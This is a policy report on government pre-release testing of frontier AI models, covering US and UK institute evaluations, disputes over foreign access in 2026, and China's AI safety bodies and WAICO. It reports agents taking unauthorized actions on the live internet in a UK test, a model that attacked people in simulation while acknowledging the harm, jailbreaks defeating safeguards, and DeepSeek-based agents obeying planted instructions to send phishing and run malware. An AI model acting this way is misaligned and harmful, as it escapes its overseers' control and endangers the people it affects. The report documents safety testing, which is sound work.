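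Both institutes tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* covers biology, hacking, software development and safeguards. Calling the tests "joint" slightly overstates the collaboration. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) quotes the institutes' description of them as "separate but complementary tests" and notes that only the American results appeared for biology. Each team used its own tasks, so a gap between their scores could not reveal a mistake by one team, as a gap had in the Network's math test.

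The clearest finding was that publicly known jailbreaks got past the model's safeguards in most cases in US AISI's tests, as they did with other companies' models at the time. The technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) explains how US AISI developed the AI grader for these tests and includes its instructions, so other evaluators could check or reuse the method.

The institutes worked for a limited period and gave Anthropic their findings before the release. No public account describes Anthropic changing the model as a result. The findings became public four weeks after the launch.

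In their second joint test, the institutes evaluated o1, which OpenAI released on 5 December 2024. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* again covers hacking, biology and software development. The model mostly performed about as well as the best earlier models, but did better on US AISI's hacking tasks. This time the results came out 13 days after the launch. Again, there is no public sign that the results led to changes in the model, though there may have been little to change given such mild findings.

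The work in 2025 had more visible effects, because the institutes concentrated on breaking safeguards while the developers repaired them. Access also lasted longer, so the testers could return to a system over several months, try new versions and check whether repairs had held. In September, OpenAI and Anthropic described the resulting changes. CAISI had found security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and OpenAI had fixed them within one business day. UK AISI had tested the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and its reports led to further repairs. Anthropic had rebuilt part of its safeguards after the testers found a general way around them.

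These are the companies' own accounts, and a company is unlikely to publicize a flaw it hasn't fixed. They are still the best evidence that sharing models with governments makes the models safer. The 2025 work led to fixes, while the 2024 joint tests resulted in a report on each model.

Access later deepened. By the summer of 2026, UK AISI could switch off the filters that developers use to block dangerous cyber requests because it was, in its words, a "trusted testing partner". It did so in the July test of Anthropic's Mythos 5, in which agents took unauthorized actions on the live internet. Such access makes a test more informative, but it also makes the tester's mistakes more dangerous.

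### The June order against foreign users

On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump's order on voluntary pre-release access, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, ordering the company to suspend exports of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 and to stop foreign nationals from using them, whether they lived in the United States or abroad. Anthropic had launched both models three days earlier. It said it could comply only by shutting them down for everyone, according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026).

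The administration feared that Chinese or Russian intelligence services could use the models for cyberattacks. As Anthropic understood it, officials believed someone had found a way around a safeguard in Fable. Anthropic replied that the method had revealed only "minor" flaws, which other public models could also find. The company accepted that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

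According to Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, security researchers at Amazon had reportedly found the method, and Amazon's chief executive told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it a day or so before the letter went out. It remained unclear whether anyone outside Amazon had checked the finding, and CAISI exists to do that kind of checking. The Pentagon had also been quarreling publicly with Anthropic since the spring. Rasser doesn't rely on the theory that the order was retaliation, and argues that even a sound technical case needs an orderly process.

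According to Rasser, the models were unavailable for 18 days, and public access to Fable 5 returned on 30 June. In other accounts, the restrictions ended on 1 July.

Read literally, the order would have covered nearly everyone who works at a foreign institute, though it was not aimed at the institutes. It even covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British security think tank RUSI, suggested that the order might be only the start of governments treating AI development as a security matter.

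The legal basis was weak. When a foreigner queries a model on an American server, the software never leaves the country, and Rasser notes that it is unsettled whether export law applies. An Anthropic customer sued on 23 June. Foreign testers often use models remotely, so if remote use counts as an export, a foreign institute may need a license for each restricted model. Otherwise, Washington will have to rely more on requests, which a company could in theory refuse.

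In late June, the White House science office and the Office of the National Cyber Director, headed by Sean Cairncross, asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time Washington had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. In July, The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* cited a CNBC report that OpenAI and Anthropic needed government approval for their lists of early users. The White House said participation was voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

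### September: American tests first

In early September, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and life sciences, without giving it to UK AISI, the first time the company had bypassed the institute. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that only American organizations tested the model. Anthropic said it was "co-ordinating with the US government" to widen access to domestic and international partners as quickly as possible. Britain's Cabinet Office said only that UK AISI continued to work closely with Anthropic.

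According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026), Anthropic gave no reason for leaving the institute out and did not connect the decision with the embarrassing British findings on Mythos 5. Retaliation is possible but not very likely, because the model was closed to all foreign organizations. Government pressure is a better explanation, given what the White House did next.

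On 24 September Politico reported that Cairncross's office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) points out that the companies had launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna two days earlier. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg on 25 September. Politico wrote that Anthropic appeared to have complied so far.

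A senior American official told Politico that the United States should make sure its own systems were secure before sharing models with partners. This argument has some merit, because a model that is good at finding software flaws may find some in American government networks, and each additional group that uses it before those flaws are repaired adds a little risk. UK AISI had also just shown that a careful institute can lose control of a test.

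But the argument supports a short head start better than shutting partners out. British hospitals and power companies use much of the same software as American ones, and are exposed to the same attacks once a model is released. If the British can't test the model before then, they lose time to prepare. A second team might also find something the first missed, which would help the Americans too.

*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the official gave Politico two further reasons. One was that the developers were "American companies", which explains why Washington could make the request but doesn't justify it. The other was that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model", which is hard to reconcile with the British record unless the policy was quite new. UK AISI had published evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5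 in the spring, and Jones adds that it tested OpenAI's Astra in early September, the same week OpenAI released it. American testers may have finished with Astra first, in which case the policy allowed British tests as long as they followed the American ones.

Being second matters more for a model like Mythos 5.1 than for one released to the public. An institute that misses the pre-release test of a public model can still buy access on launch day, though only with the safeguards on. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.1 only through programs for approved users, so a foreign institute without approval cannot buy access at launch.

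In August, before the dispute over Mythos 5.1, the University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) warned that Washington could now withdraw models by government order just as they were becoming important to network defense. It also called national control of AI "a complex problem". Britain could develop its own frontier models at enormous cost, or depend on American ones and try to get better terms.

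### The October reversal and access since

On 11 October, less than three weeks after the request became public, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed it, so American developers could again give UK AISI early access without angering the White House. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) carried the story from Reuters and commented that the change signaled a softer stance on international safety work. Two days earlier, Trump's AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents with their models.

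Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, confirmed the change on 12 October and said he was "very confident" that Britain would be able to test the latest models. The Telegraph reported that Narayan had lobbied for the reversal. He credited a recent summit of ministers and technology executives hosted by King Charles. When asked whether the arrangement would last, he was less sure, and said that a country that depends on foreign technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Bloomberg, quoted in Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

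UK AISI had also been tightening its own security. On 1 October it published an update on changes to the environment where it tests dangerous capabilities and the work that remained. No official has said that this influenced Washington, but the tighter security removed one good reason for refusing access.

It is harder to tell what the British have received since. As of 25 November, UK AISI's blog had no post about a model released after the reversal. Its most detailed work on a named model in that period was *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which examined why the model had misbehaved in July. The study recreated the original test in simulation and found that the model often attacked people even when it said, if asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. The study shows that UK AISI could still do serious work on an Anthropic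 model, but Mythos 5 was by then more than four months old and had a successor.

The silence is only weak evidence that the companies refused access. UK AISI's post on Astra came out on 28 September, more than three weeks after the release, so a test in November might not have produced a post by the end of the month. The British government also avoids saying which models it is testing. In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether UK AISI had received early access to the latest models of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta, and Narayan replied that the government "does not give a running commentary", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That policy protects companies' launch plans, but it would also make it hard for Parliament to find out if the access stopped again.

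### The choices for a government

The American government has to decide whether its own testers go first. Suppose they take the full 30 days that the June order allows, and the British need two weeks. If the British wait, the company must either delay the release by two weeks or launch before the British have finished. If both start on the first day, the release isn't delayed, and each team can ask the other about a strange result while there is still time to act on it. A reasonable compromise would give the Americans a few days alone to look for urgent threats to their own networks. In practice, those few days could grow to fill the whole period, because no one in Washington loses anything if the British run out of time.

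The partners also have to choose between sharing the model and sharing only the test results. Results are safer to send and take little effort to produce, and they may be enough for a small institute that couldn't test the model properly anyway. But relying on them requires a lot of trust, because someone who sees only a score can't tell how hard the tester tried to bring out what the model can do. If the model is unreleased, the partner can't run a quick check of its own either.

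Between these two extremes, an institute might use the model through an ordinary connection, use it with the safeguards off, or study its inner workings on the developer's premises. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, published by RUSI, lists threats and provides an "Access–Risk Matrix" for matching the depth of access to the danger of theft or misuse. This is a better way to decide than considering only the tester's country. Both British and American experts would probably qualify for deep access to some models but not others.

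Another option is to send the testers to the model. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told members of Parliament that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks, "potentially embedded within the AI labs" (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Embedding would reduce the risk of a leak in transit and might let testers learn much more than they could from a few weeks of remote access. It would not protect them from a repeat of the June order, which also applied to foreign nationals inside the United States.

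Classified results can include full details of an attack and draw on intelligence about who might attempt it. Britain can probably see many of these results, but most of the Network, like independent researchers and the public, learns only what the US and British institutes publish. The joint reports of 2024 let outsiders examine the methods and point out mistakes. Canada's division of audiences into developers, trusted bodies and the public would suit a pair of institutes well. Publication is easiest when the model is Chinese, as Kimi K3 was, because neither institute risks upsetting a developer it depends on.

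Britain could also pass a law requiring tests before a company sells a model there. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that in August Narayan defended the voluntary system but did not rule out legislation. A company that wanted British customers would have a strong reason to comply with such a law. But if the White House asked developers to withhold a model, most would probably rather delay a British launch than defy the request, so a British law would work best alongside an American promise not to interfere.

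On the American side, Rasser proposes that Congress create a security review agency with its own legal powers, protection against capture by industry, and a path toward "allied mutual recognition", meaning that the United States and its allies would accept one another's reviews. This process would be slower than a phone call between a minister and the White House, and the agency's judgments could still become political. But allies would have the considerable advantage of being able to read the rules before a model was due for release.

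### Signs of a broken link

Governments seldom announce that they have stopped cooperating, so the first sign is often in the document a company publishes with a new model. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum*, which accompanied the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, named the American institute, the British institute and METR, an independent evaluator. A later document that names only American testers could be such a sign, especially if the same company's previous one named a British tester.

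A single omission of a foreign tester may be innocent, since the update may have been too small to justify another test, or the institute may have been busy or have asked for its part to stay private. Two or three major releases in a row without a foreign tester would be much harder to explain. A developer's wording about access can also be a clue. Several weeks before Politico reported the White House's request, Anthropic had publicly said that Mythos 5.1 was available only to American organizations.

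The institute's own publications are a slower guide to whether it still has early access. If UK AISI writes only about models released weeks earlier, or keeps studying an old version after a new one has appeared, it may have lost that access. Joint reports can continue in the meantime and wrongly suggest that the arrangement still works, since the two institutes can test an open-weight Chinese model together without asking an American company for anything.

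Companies could make government testing easier to follow by stating in each release document which governments tested the model, for how many days, and whether the safeguards were on. These details would not reveal a weakness. British members of Parliament would have had this information in September, instead of getting it from leaks to the press.

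## China's AI safety bodies and the organization it founded

A foreign institute looking for a Chinese partner can choose from several bodies, but none does everything that UK AISI or CAISI does. The official counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), represents China abroad. It does not seem to test models itself, but some of its member institutions do. Government ministries make the rules. The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China founded with other states in July 2026, is a treaty body with no testing role so far. The most workable link would probably be an agreement with CnAISDA in which one of its members, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), does the testing and a ministry confirms in writing that both organizations may take part.

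### CnAISDA, the official counterpart

*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment study based on dozens of interviews, gives the fullest account of CnAISDA. Chinese experts became interested in having an institute after Britain and the United States announced theirs in late 2023. During 2024 several groups in Beijing and Shanghai bid for the role, and some claimed on their websites to represent the Chinese institute. China had still not named an institute by October 2024, so for *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, Elmgren and Guest (2024) had to search public sources for government-linked bodies doing similar work.

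CnAISDA, which launched in February 2025 at a side event of the Paris AI summit, is a coalition that includes several of the likely candidates; the government did not choose just one of them. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* notes that an official list of side events called it "the Chinese equivalent of the AI Safety Institute". At the launch, Xue Lan, a Tsinghua University dean who advises China's cabinet, presented it as a collaborative network, according to *AI Safety in China #19*, a newsletter from the Beijing-based organization Concordia AI.

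Its members include Tsinghua, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) and two research bodies under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development. The latter is a surprising choice, since it has little to do with AI and its services include testing for the military industry. Singer and colleagues suggest it may be there to provide administrative support, or to represent industry's interests among people worried about safety.

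Tsinghua is the center of the group. CnAISDA's address and telephone number are there, as are several of its best-known figures. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that AI would eliminate humanity if people did nothing about it. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, is not listed on CnAISDA's website but announced its creation in Paris and in a newspaper article. A foreign institute would therefore be dealing with people who have publicly taken catastrophic risks seriously for years, which some officials in the Network's own governments have not done.

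In June 2025 the association seemed to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, and its website was only in English. Fu wrote that it was "established with government support". Singer and colleagues find this credible but could not establish which part of the government gave the support. Their best guess was the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency. CnAISDA may have grown since June, but in October 2025 AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* still described it as facing obstacles to "turning ambition into influence".

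A document CnAISDA shared at the launch proposed that scientists and governments agree on red lines and set early warning thresholds for systems that might threaten humanity. It also proposed that the international community be able to curb the spread and operation of dangerous models. These proposals go well beyond the Network's advice on how to run a benchmark. But the document gave the United Nations the central role in governance and left the safety institutes to hold discussions and share good practice, so it offers little support for a governing body made up of safety institutes.

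### Regulators, standards and laboratories

Other parts of the Chinese system hold the power to compel companies. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the science ministry and the industry ministry have shaped China's AI rules. Since 2023, these rules have required companies that offer generative AI to carry out safety evaluations, mainly to prevent politically sensitive content. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and a model that has passed a Chinese "safety" evaluation may never have been tested on pathogens or hacking.

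The scope of Chinese oversight could widen. In July 2024 the Communist Party's leaders set a goal of creating an AI safety supervision system, without saying which risks it should cover. In April 2025 the Politburo, the party's top leadership, held a study session on AI. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. A regulator that ran such a system would be a better source than CnAISDA for what China knows about unreleased models.

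The State Administration for Market Regulation is partly responsible for AI standards. In November 2026 the agency said that China had led the development of 78 international AI standards, according to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026). Of these, 29 are general standards on matters such as data governance and trustworthiness, and 49 are for particular uses such as smart cities and manufacturing. The total measures effort but not how many countries use the standards. The item closest to the Network's concerns was still a proposal, a guideline that China drafted with several other countries on the risks of generative AI, such as deepfakes and the "poisoning" of models.

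A partner that wanted to run tests would have to work with the laboratories. CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and BAAI have done substantial work on evaluations. Some of their tests look for output that the government considers harmful to China's image. Others resemble UK AISI's, such as checks on whether a model would help someone make dangerous chemicals. Chinese scientists have also published SALAD-Bench, a benchmark that covers help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and psychological manipulation. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, a municipal body whose director, Zeng Yi, has briefed the UN Security Council on AI, also seems to run safety tests on Chinese models. Singer and colleagues caution that the quality of Chinese evaluations is sometimes unclear. Using common methods would be the obvious way to check. If CAICT and UK AISI ran the same benchmark on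 the same open-weight model, each could read the other's transcripts, as the first three Network teams did in 2024.

CAICT is the strongest candidate for this work. It already looks for foreign partners. At a UN technology summit in Geneva in July 2026, it launched an initiative asking organizations worldwide to pool their evaluation capabilities and benchmarks (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). It may also have a route to developers through an industry alliance guided by its parent ministry. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, have signed safety commitments published by the alliance. Singer and colleagues raise the possibility that CAICT and the alliance could use these commitments to bring Chinese practice closer to international standards. The commitments do not give foreign testers access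 to models, but CAICT would know which companies to ask for it.

Singapore, a Network member, has already worked with BAAI on red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. BAAI would be an awkward partner for CAISI, though, because CAISI's parent, the US Commerce Department, has put BAAI on its Entity List of organizations subject to trade restrictions.

### How they compare with CAISI and UK AISI

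| | CnAISDA | CAICT | CAISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main job | Represents China abroad and advises the government | Research and testing | Testing, guidelines and standards, with an eye to American competitiveness | Testing and research on the risks of advanced AI |
| Place in the state | Coalition with government support from an unknown source | Under the industry ministry | In the Commerce Department; answers informally to the White House | In the science ministry |
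| Tests models? | Not as of mid-2025 | Yes, but its access to unreleased models is unclear | Yes, including unreleased models | Yes, including unreleased models |
| Money and staff | Apparently none of its own in mid-2025 | – | Up to $10 million in fiscal 2026 | About £50 million a year and over 100 staff, according to Singer and colleagues |
| Can it speak for the government? | In discussions abroad, within unclear limits | Probably only on technical matters | Yes, if the White House agrees | Yes, as part of a ministry |

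None of the four is independent of its government, but interference with a Chinese body would be much less likely to become public. A senator protested publicly when the White House halted CAISI's reports, and newspapers revealed its later request to keep new models from UK AISI. In China, university presidents are generally party officials, and universities keep their research in line with national goals. A foreign partner should therefore rely on a Chinese result mainly where it can repeat the test, which is easy with an open-weight model and nearly impossible with an unreleased one.

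CnAISDA's vague status helps Beijing because the organization's experts can explore an idea with foreigners without committing the government, and officials can disown the idea if it goes badly. But this status also makes CnAISDA a weak partner for any work that depends on a promise, such as keeping a dangerous finding secret. CAISI has a milder version of this problem, so an agreement between the two could easily fail because neither has the power to keep it.

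### How China founded WAICO

Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI organization at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. President Xi Jinping took up the idea that autumn at the summit of APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic group. The United States skipped the leaders' part of the summit. From the beginning, Chinese officials presented the plan as an answer to developing countries' call to narrow the digital divide. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) repeated this point in June 2026 and reported that preparations were speeding up.

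Representatives of 29 countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, the day before that year's conference opened. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organization headquartered in Shanghai. Its purpose is to promote cooperation and global governance on AI, and to ensure that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body of post-Soviet states, lists more specific functions: harmonizing technical standards, making AI products work together and supporting open-source software.

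More countries soon followed. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records eight further signatures on 30 and 31 July, from Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. By November the Foreign Ministry was counting 38 founding members. (The eight bring the total only to 37. The other may be a later signatory, or China itself if the original 29 were all foreign.)

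China's legislature voted to ratify the agreement on 6 November (Xinhua, *Roundup*, 2026). Three days later, a Foreign Ministry spokesman said that China was the first country to ratify it and would keep working to get the organization running, with a focus on practical cooperation and training for developing countries (Cao and Sun, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, 2026). So WAICO had a treaty, a host city and a list of members, but was not yet operating.

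The official announcements do not describe WAICO's organs, how members vote, what they pay or whether anyone can refuse an applicant. Practice so far suggests that joining is easy. Several of the July signatories sent only an ambassador, and Vietnam sent its chargé d'affaires, the acting head of its embassy. The spokesman also said that China welcomes more members. The Network, by contrast, has no published way to apply.

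Official and press accounts name no member of the Network among the signatories. The 29 included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). That leaves only one other country from outside Africa and Asia, so the Network's Western members almost certainly did not sign. The regional totals do not rule out Kenya, Singapore, Japan or South Korea, though Japan or South Korea would be a great surprise. Kenya would be the most natural fit, because it is a developing country where, according to Chinese state media, jointly developed AI systems already help farmers increase their yields.

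WAICO does not seem to do any testing, and none of its announced functions requires it to. One of those functions, "harmonizing technical standards", could eventually include standards for evaluations, but WAICO's members would need people who can run those evaluations.

### China's case, and the reply

China argues that a few rich countries and companies should not write the rules for a technology that affects everyone. *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in the state newspaper Economic Daily, describes AI governance as fragmented and developing countries as seriously under-represented in it. China Today's *From solo to symphony* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres made a similar point in Shanghai, saying that "every nation needs a seat at the table".

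Much of this is true. The Network has one African member and none from Latin America. A UN scientific panel found that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, which leaves about 10% for all other countries. Xi also objected to countries stretching the idea of national security to put their own safety above that of others. Many governments in the audience probably thought of Washington's order a month earlier that Anthropic cut off all foreign users of its two newest models.

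The second part of the argument concerns capacity. In the Xinhua interview *专家：中国推动人工智能全球治理迈向体系化新阶段* (2026), the head of a digital-economy academy in Singapore points out that some countries lack the computers, data, skilled people and regulators to use AI or control it, and that they may fall further behind if international governance deals only with risk. He adds that global safety will have a firmer basis when more countries can govern AI themselves. Many governments seem to share this priority. In consultations before the first UN dialogue on AI governance, in July 2026, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most others put safety first.

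China has backed the argument with specific offers. It has promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training courses and seminars over five years. It has also promised to set up cooperation centers with groups such as the African Union and the League of Arab States, and to help 30 countries use MAZU, its AI system for weather warnings. These promises come from China, not WAICO, but they make membership of a Chinese-led organization more attractive.

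Critics reply that all of this builds Chinese influence. Hsiao (2026), in *China moves to institutionalize its vision for global AI governance*, sees WAICO as part of a bid to shape the rules, and Tanner and colleagues see an ambition to build an "alternative institutional structure". China proposed the organization, hosts it and ratified first, which fits this reading. Countries that train their officials in China and install Chinese systems will find Chinese standards convenient. Xi also recognized a central role for the United Nations while founding a body outside it, which creates some tension in China's position. WAICO has 38 members, about a fifth of the number of countries that took part in the UN dialogue. China could fairly answer that the dialogue has a mandate to meet only once more, in May 2027, whereas WAICO is supposed to be permanent.

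Seeking influence is a weak objection on its own, since the United States does the same. CAISI's mandate includes American "dominance" of international standards, and the State Department runs Pax Silica, a partnership on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths that had 24 signatories by the end of June 2026. A more useful test of WAICO is whether its members can outvote or overrule the host. If they can, a developing country gains a real voice. If China appoints the staff, funds the organization and sets the agenda, that country has exchanged rules written in a few Western capitals for rules written in Beijing. The published accounts of the agreement do not make clear how much power members have over China.

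Some governments see no need to choose. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and signed the WAICO agreement in July.

### Where WAICO and the Network overlap

The Network and WAICO both want more countries to be able to take part in AI governance. Inclusion is one of the Network's founding aims, and its joint tests covered languages such as Kiswahili, Telugu and Farsi. People in some WAICO countries speak some of these languages, and their governments could use the results when choosing which models to buy. WAICO is likely to do more to help countries take part than the Network, which has never had much money for training.

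Standards are the other subject the two share, and their work on them could conflict. A shared way of reporting test results would suit both. But if WAICO adopted its own evaluation standard for 38 countries, a developer might have to test the same model twice, and a government without its own experts would struggle to tell which result to believe.

The groups have little in common on dangerous capabilities. None of WAICO's announced functions covers testing for them, and its support for open-source AI may make such testing less useful, since nobody can recall an open-weight model. Fu has defended open models, arguing that their transparency makes problems easier to detect, but has conceded that they may be easier to misuse. WAICO could share warnings about such models with countries that have no institute, but it would need to get those warnings from testers, who in China work at CAICT and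 the laboratories.

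## Ways China could take part, and what stands against each

China could take part in the institutes' work in five main ways. From least to most demanding, it could exchange warnings of AI accidents, exchange published test methods, attend the Network's meetings as an observer, run joint tests on open-weight models, or share access to unreleased models. Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for warnings, but they have not said publicly what should go through it. Exchanging published methods and jointly testing open-weight models are the most promising next steps, because anyone can already get the methods and the models. American developers are very unlikely to let Chinese testers use an unreleased model.

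### From Bletchley to Shenzhen

Other governments have usually included China in broad talks about the dangers of AI but left it out of testing. On 1 November 2023, China joined 27 other countries and the European Union in signing the Bletchley Declaration, which listed "tools for safety testing" among the things governments should pursue. The next day, a smaller group of governments that did not include China agreed with leading developers on a plan for testing new models. China also did not sign the Seoul statement of May 2024, and when the Network began that November, China had no official institute that could have joined.

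American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese protested against American technology restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. They held no second round while Joe Biden was president, although Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

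At the Beijing summit of May 2026, which prompted Lehane's remarks, the two governments agreed to new talks on AI safety. Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop* that by September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was open to discussing "shared risks" with China. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng then held the first AI dialogue in New York as part of their trade negotiations, according to CCTV News, the Chinese state broadcaster. This setting made the Treasury the lead agency on the American side, although most of the technical knowledge is at CAISI and the intelligence agencies.

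Trump and Xi made the dialogue official at their Washington summit of 23 to 25 September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical announcements from the two governments. Both announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents and another exchange, which the White House promised "by" November and Beijing "in" November. The White House called the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while Beijing called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the White House also said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but Beijing kept calling it AI.

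Analysts thought the summit had achieved something but was not a breakthrough. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to make stable relations last (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*).

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the two sides expected to use the next round of talks to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This was closer to CAISI's own work than any earlier statement about the talks.

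Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the APEC summit. Public accounts of the meeting do not mention testing. Trump told NBC that both leaders favored "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what those would be, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). According to the Chinese account, Xi asked for more communication and coordination on AI's security risks and said AI must always remain under human control (Xiong, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026).

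A day later Bessent described a more definite result, saying that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese account has nothing about military decisions, so it is hard to know how much Beijing thinks it has promised.

It is also unclear whether the November round took place. As of early December, neither government seems to have announced a separate meeting of the dialogue. On 24 November, a caption in Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a column in the Chinese magazine Caixin, still described the round as due that month. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would "advance" the dialogue, so officials may count the talks there as the round. If so, the round produced no published agreement on testing or on how the incident channel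 should work. The leaders have another chance in mid-December, when they expect to meet at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Whether to include China at all

The broadest argument for including China is that a serious AI accident in one country could hurt people in every country. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University and other scientists made this argument together in Venice in September 2024, when they urged states to prepare jointly for emergencies. The argument is sound, but it mainly supports exchanging warnings, because a government can learn that a foreign model has escaped its developer's control without seeing the tests run on it.

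Open-weight models are a better reason to test together. Chinese companies release some of the strongest, and people around the world build products on them. CAISI reported in September 2025 that downloads of DeepSeek's models from model-sharing platforms had risen nearly 1,000% since January. If CAICT could bring Chinese safety practice closer to international standards, as Singer and colleagues suggested it might, foreign users of those models would benefit too.

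CAISI and UK AISI already download Chinese models and test them without asking Beijing, so skeptics can argue that cooperation is unnecessary. But the institutes can test these models only after release, when the developer can no longer take them back. Foreign testers who want problems fixed before release need contacts in China.

Former American officials have made a more self-interested argument, according to Chow (2026) in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. They say talks about AI safety give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. China would gain similar insight into the United States.

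The strongest objection to including China is that sensitive tests could leak. A good test for biological weapons skills contains questions whose answers would help someone make a weapon, and detailed results on hacking can reveal which attacks work. In September, Cairncross's office did not want even British testers to see new models before American testers had finished, so it is very unlikely to approve of sending such tests to China. However, much useful testing isn't sensitive. For example, researchers in many countries publish tests of whether an AI agent obeys malicious instructions planted on a web page, and China could take part in that work without learning any secrets.

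Other critics fear that China would gain respectability from taking part and then ignore its commitments. Liz Truss, the former British prime minister, asked her successor Rishi Sunak to withdraw China's invitation to Bletchley, arguing that Beijing sees AI as a means of state control. Sunak had already defended the invitation, saying there could be "no serious strategy for AI without at least trying to engage" all the leading AI powers.

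Truss's objection is strongest against giving China a seat that brings status and few duties. It is much weaker against a joint test, because a partner that doesn't do the work has no results to show. The Network's existing members have not bound themselves to follow its guidance either, so it would be odd to exclude China only because it might not comply.

### CAISI's reports on Chinese models

CAISI is an awkward partner for a Chinese institute because it is tasked with assessing adversaries' AI. In its best-known report of this kind, published on 30 September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, some public and some private.

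DeepSeek did worst on security. When the testers used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as agents running on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware.

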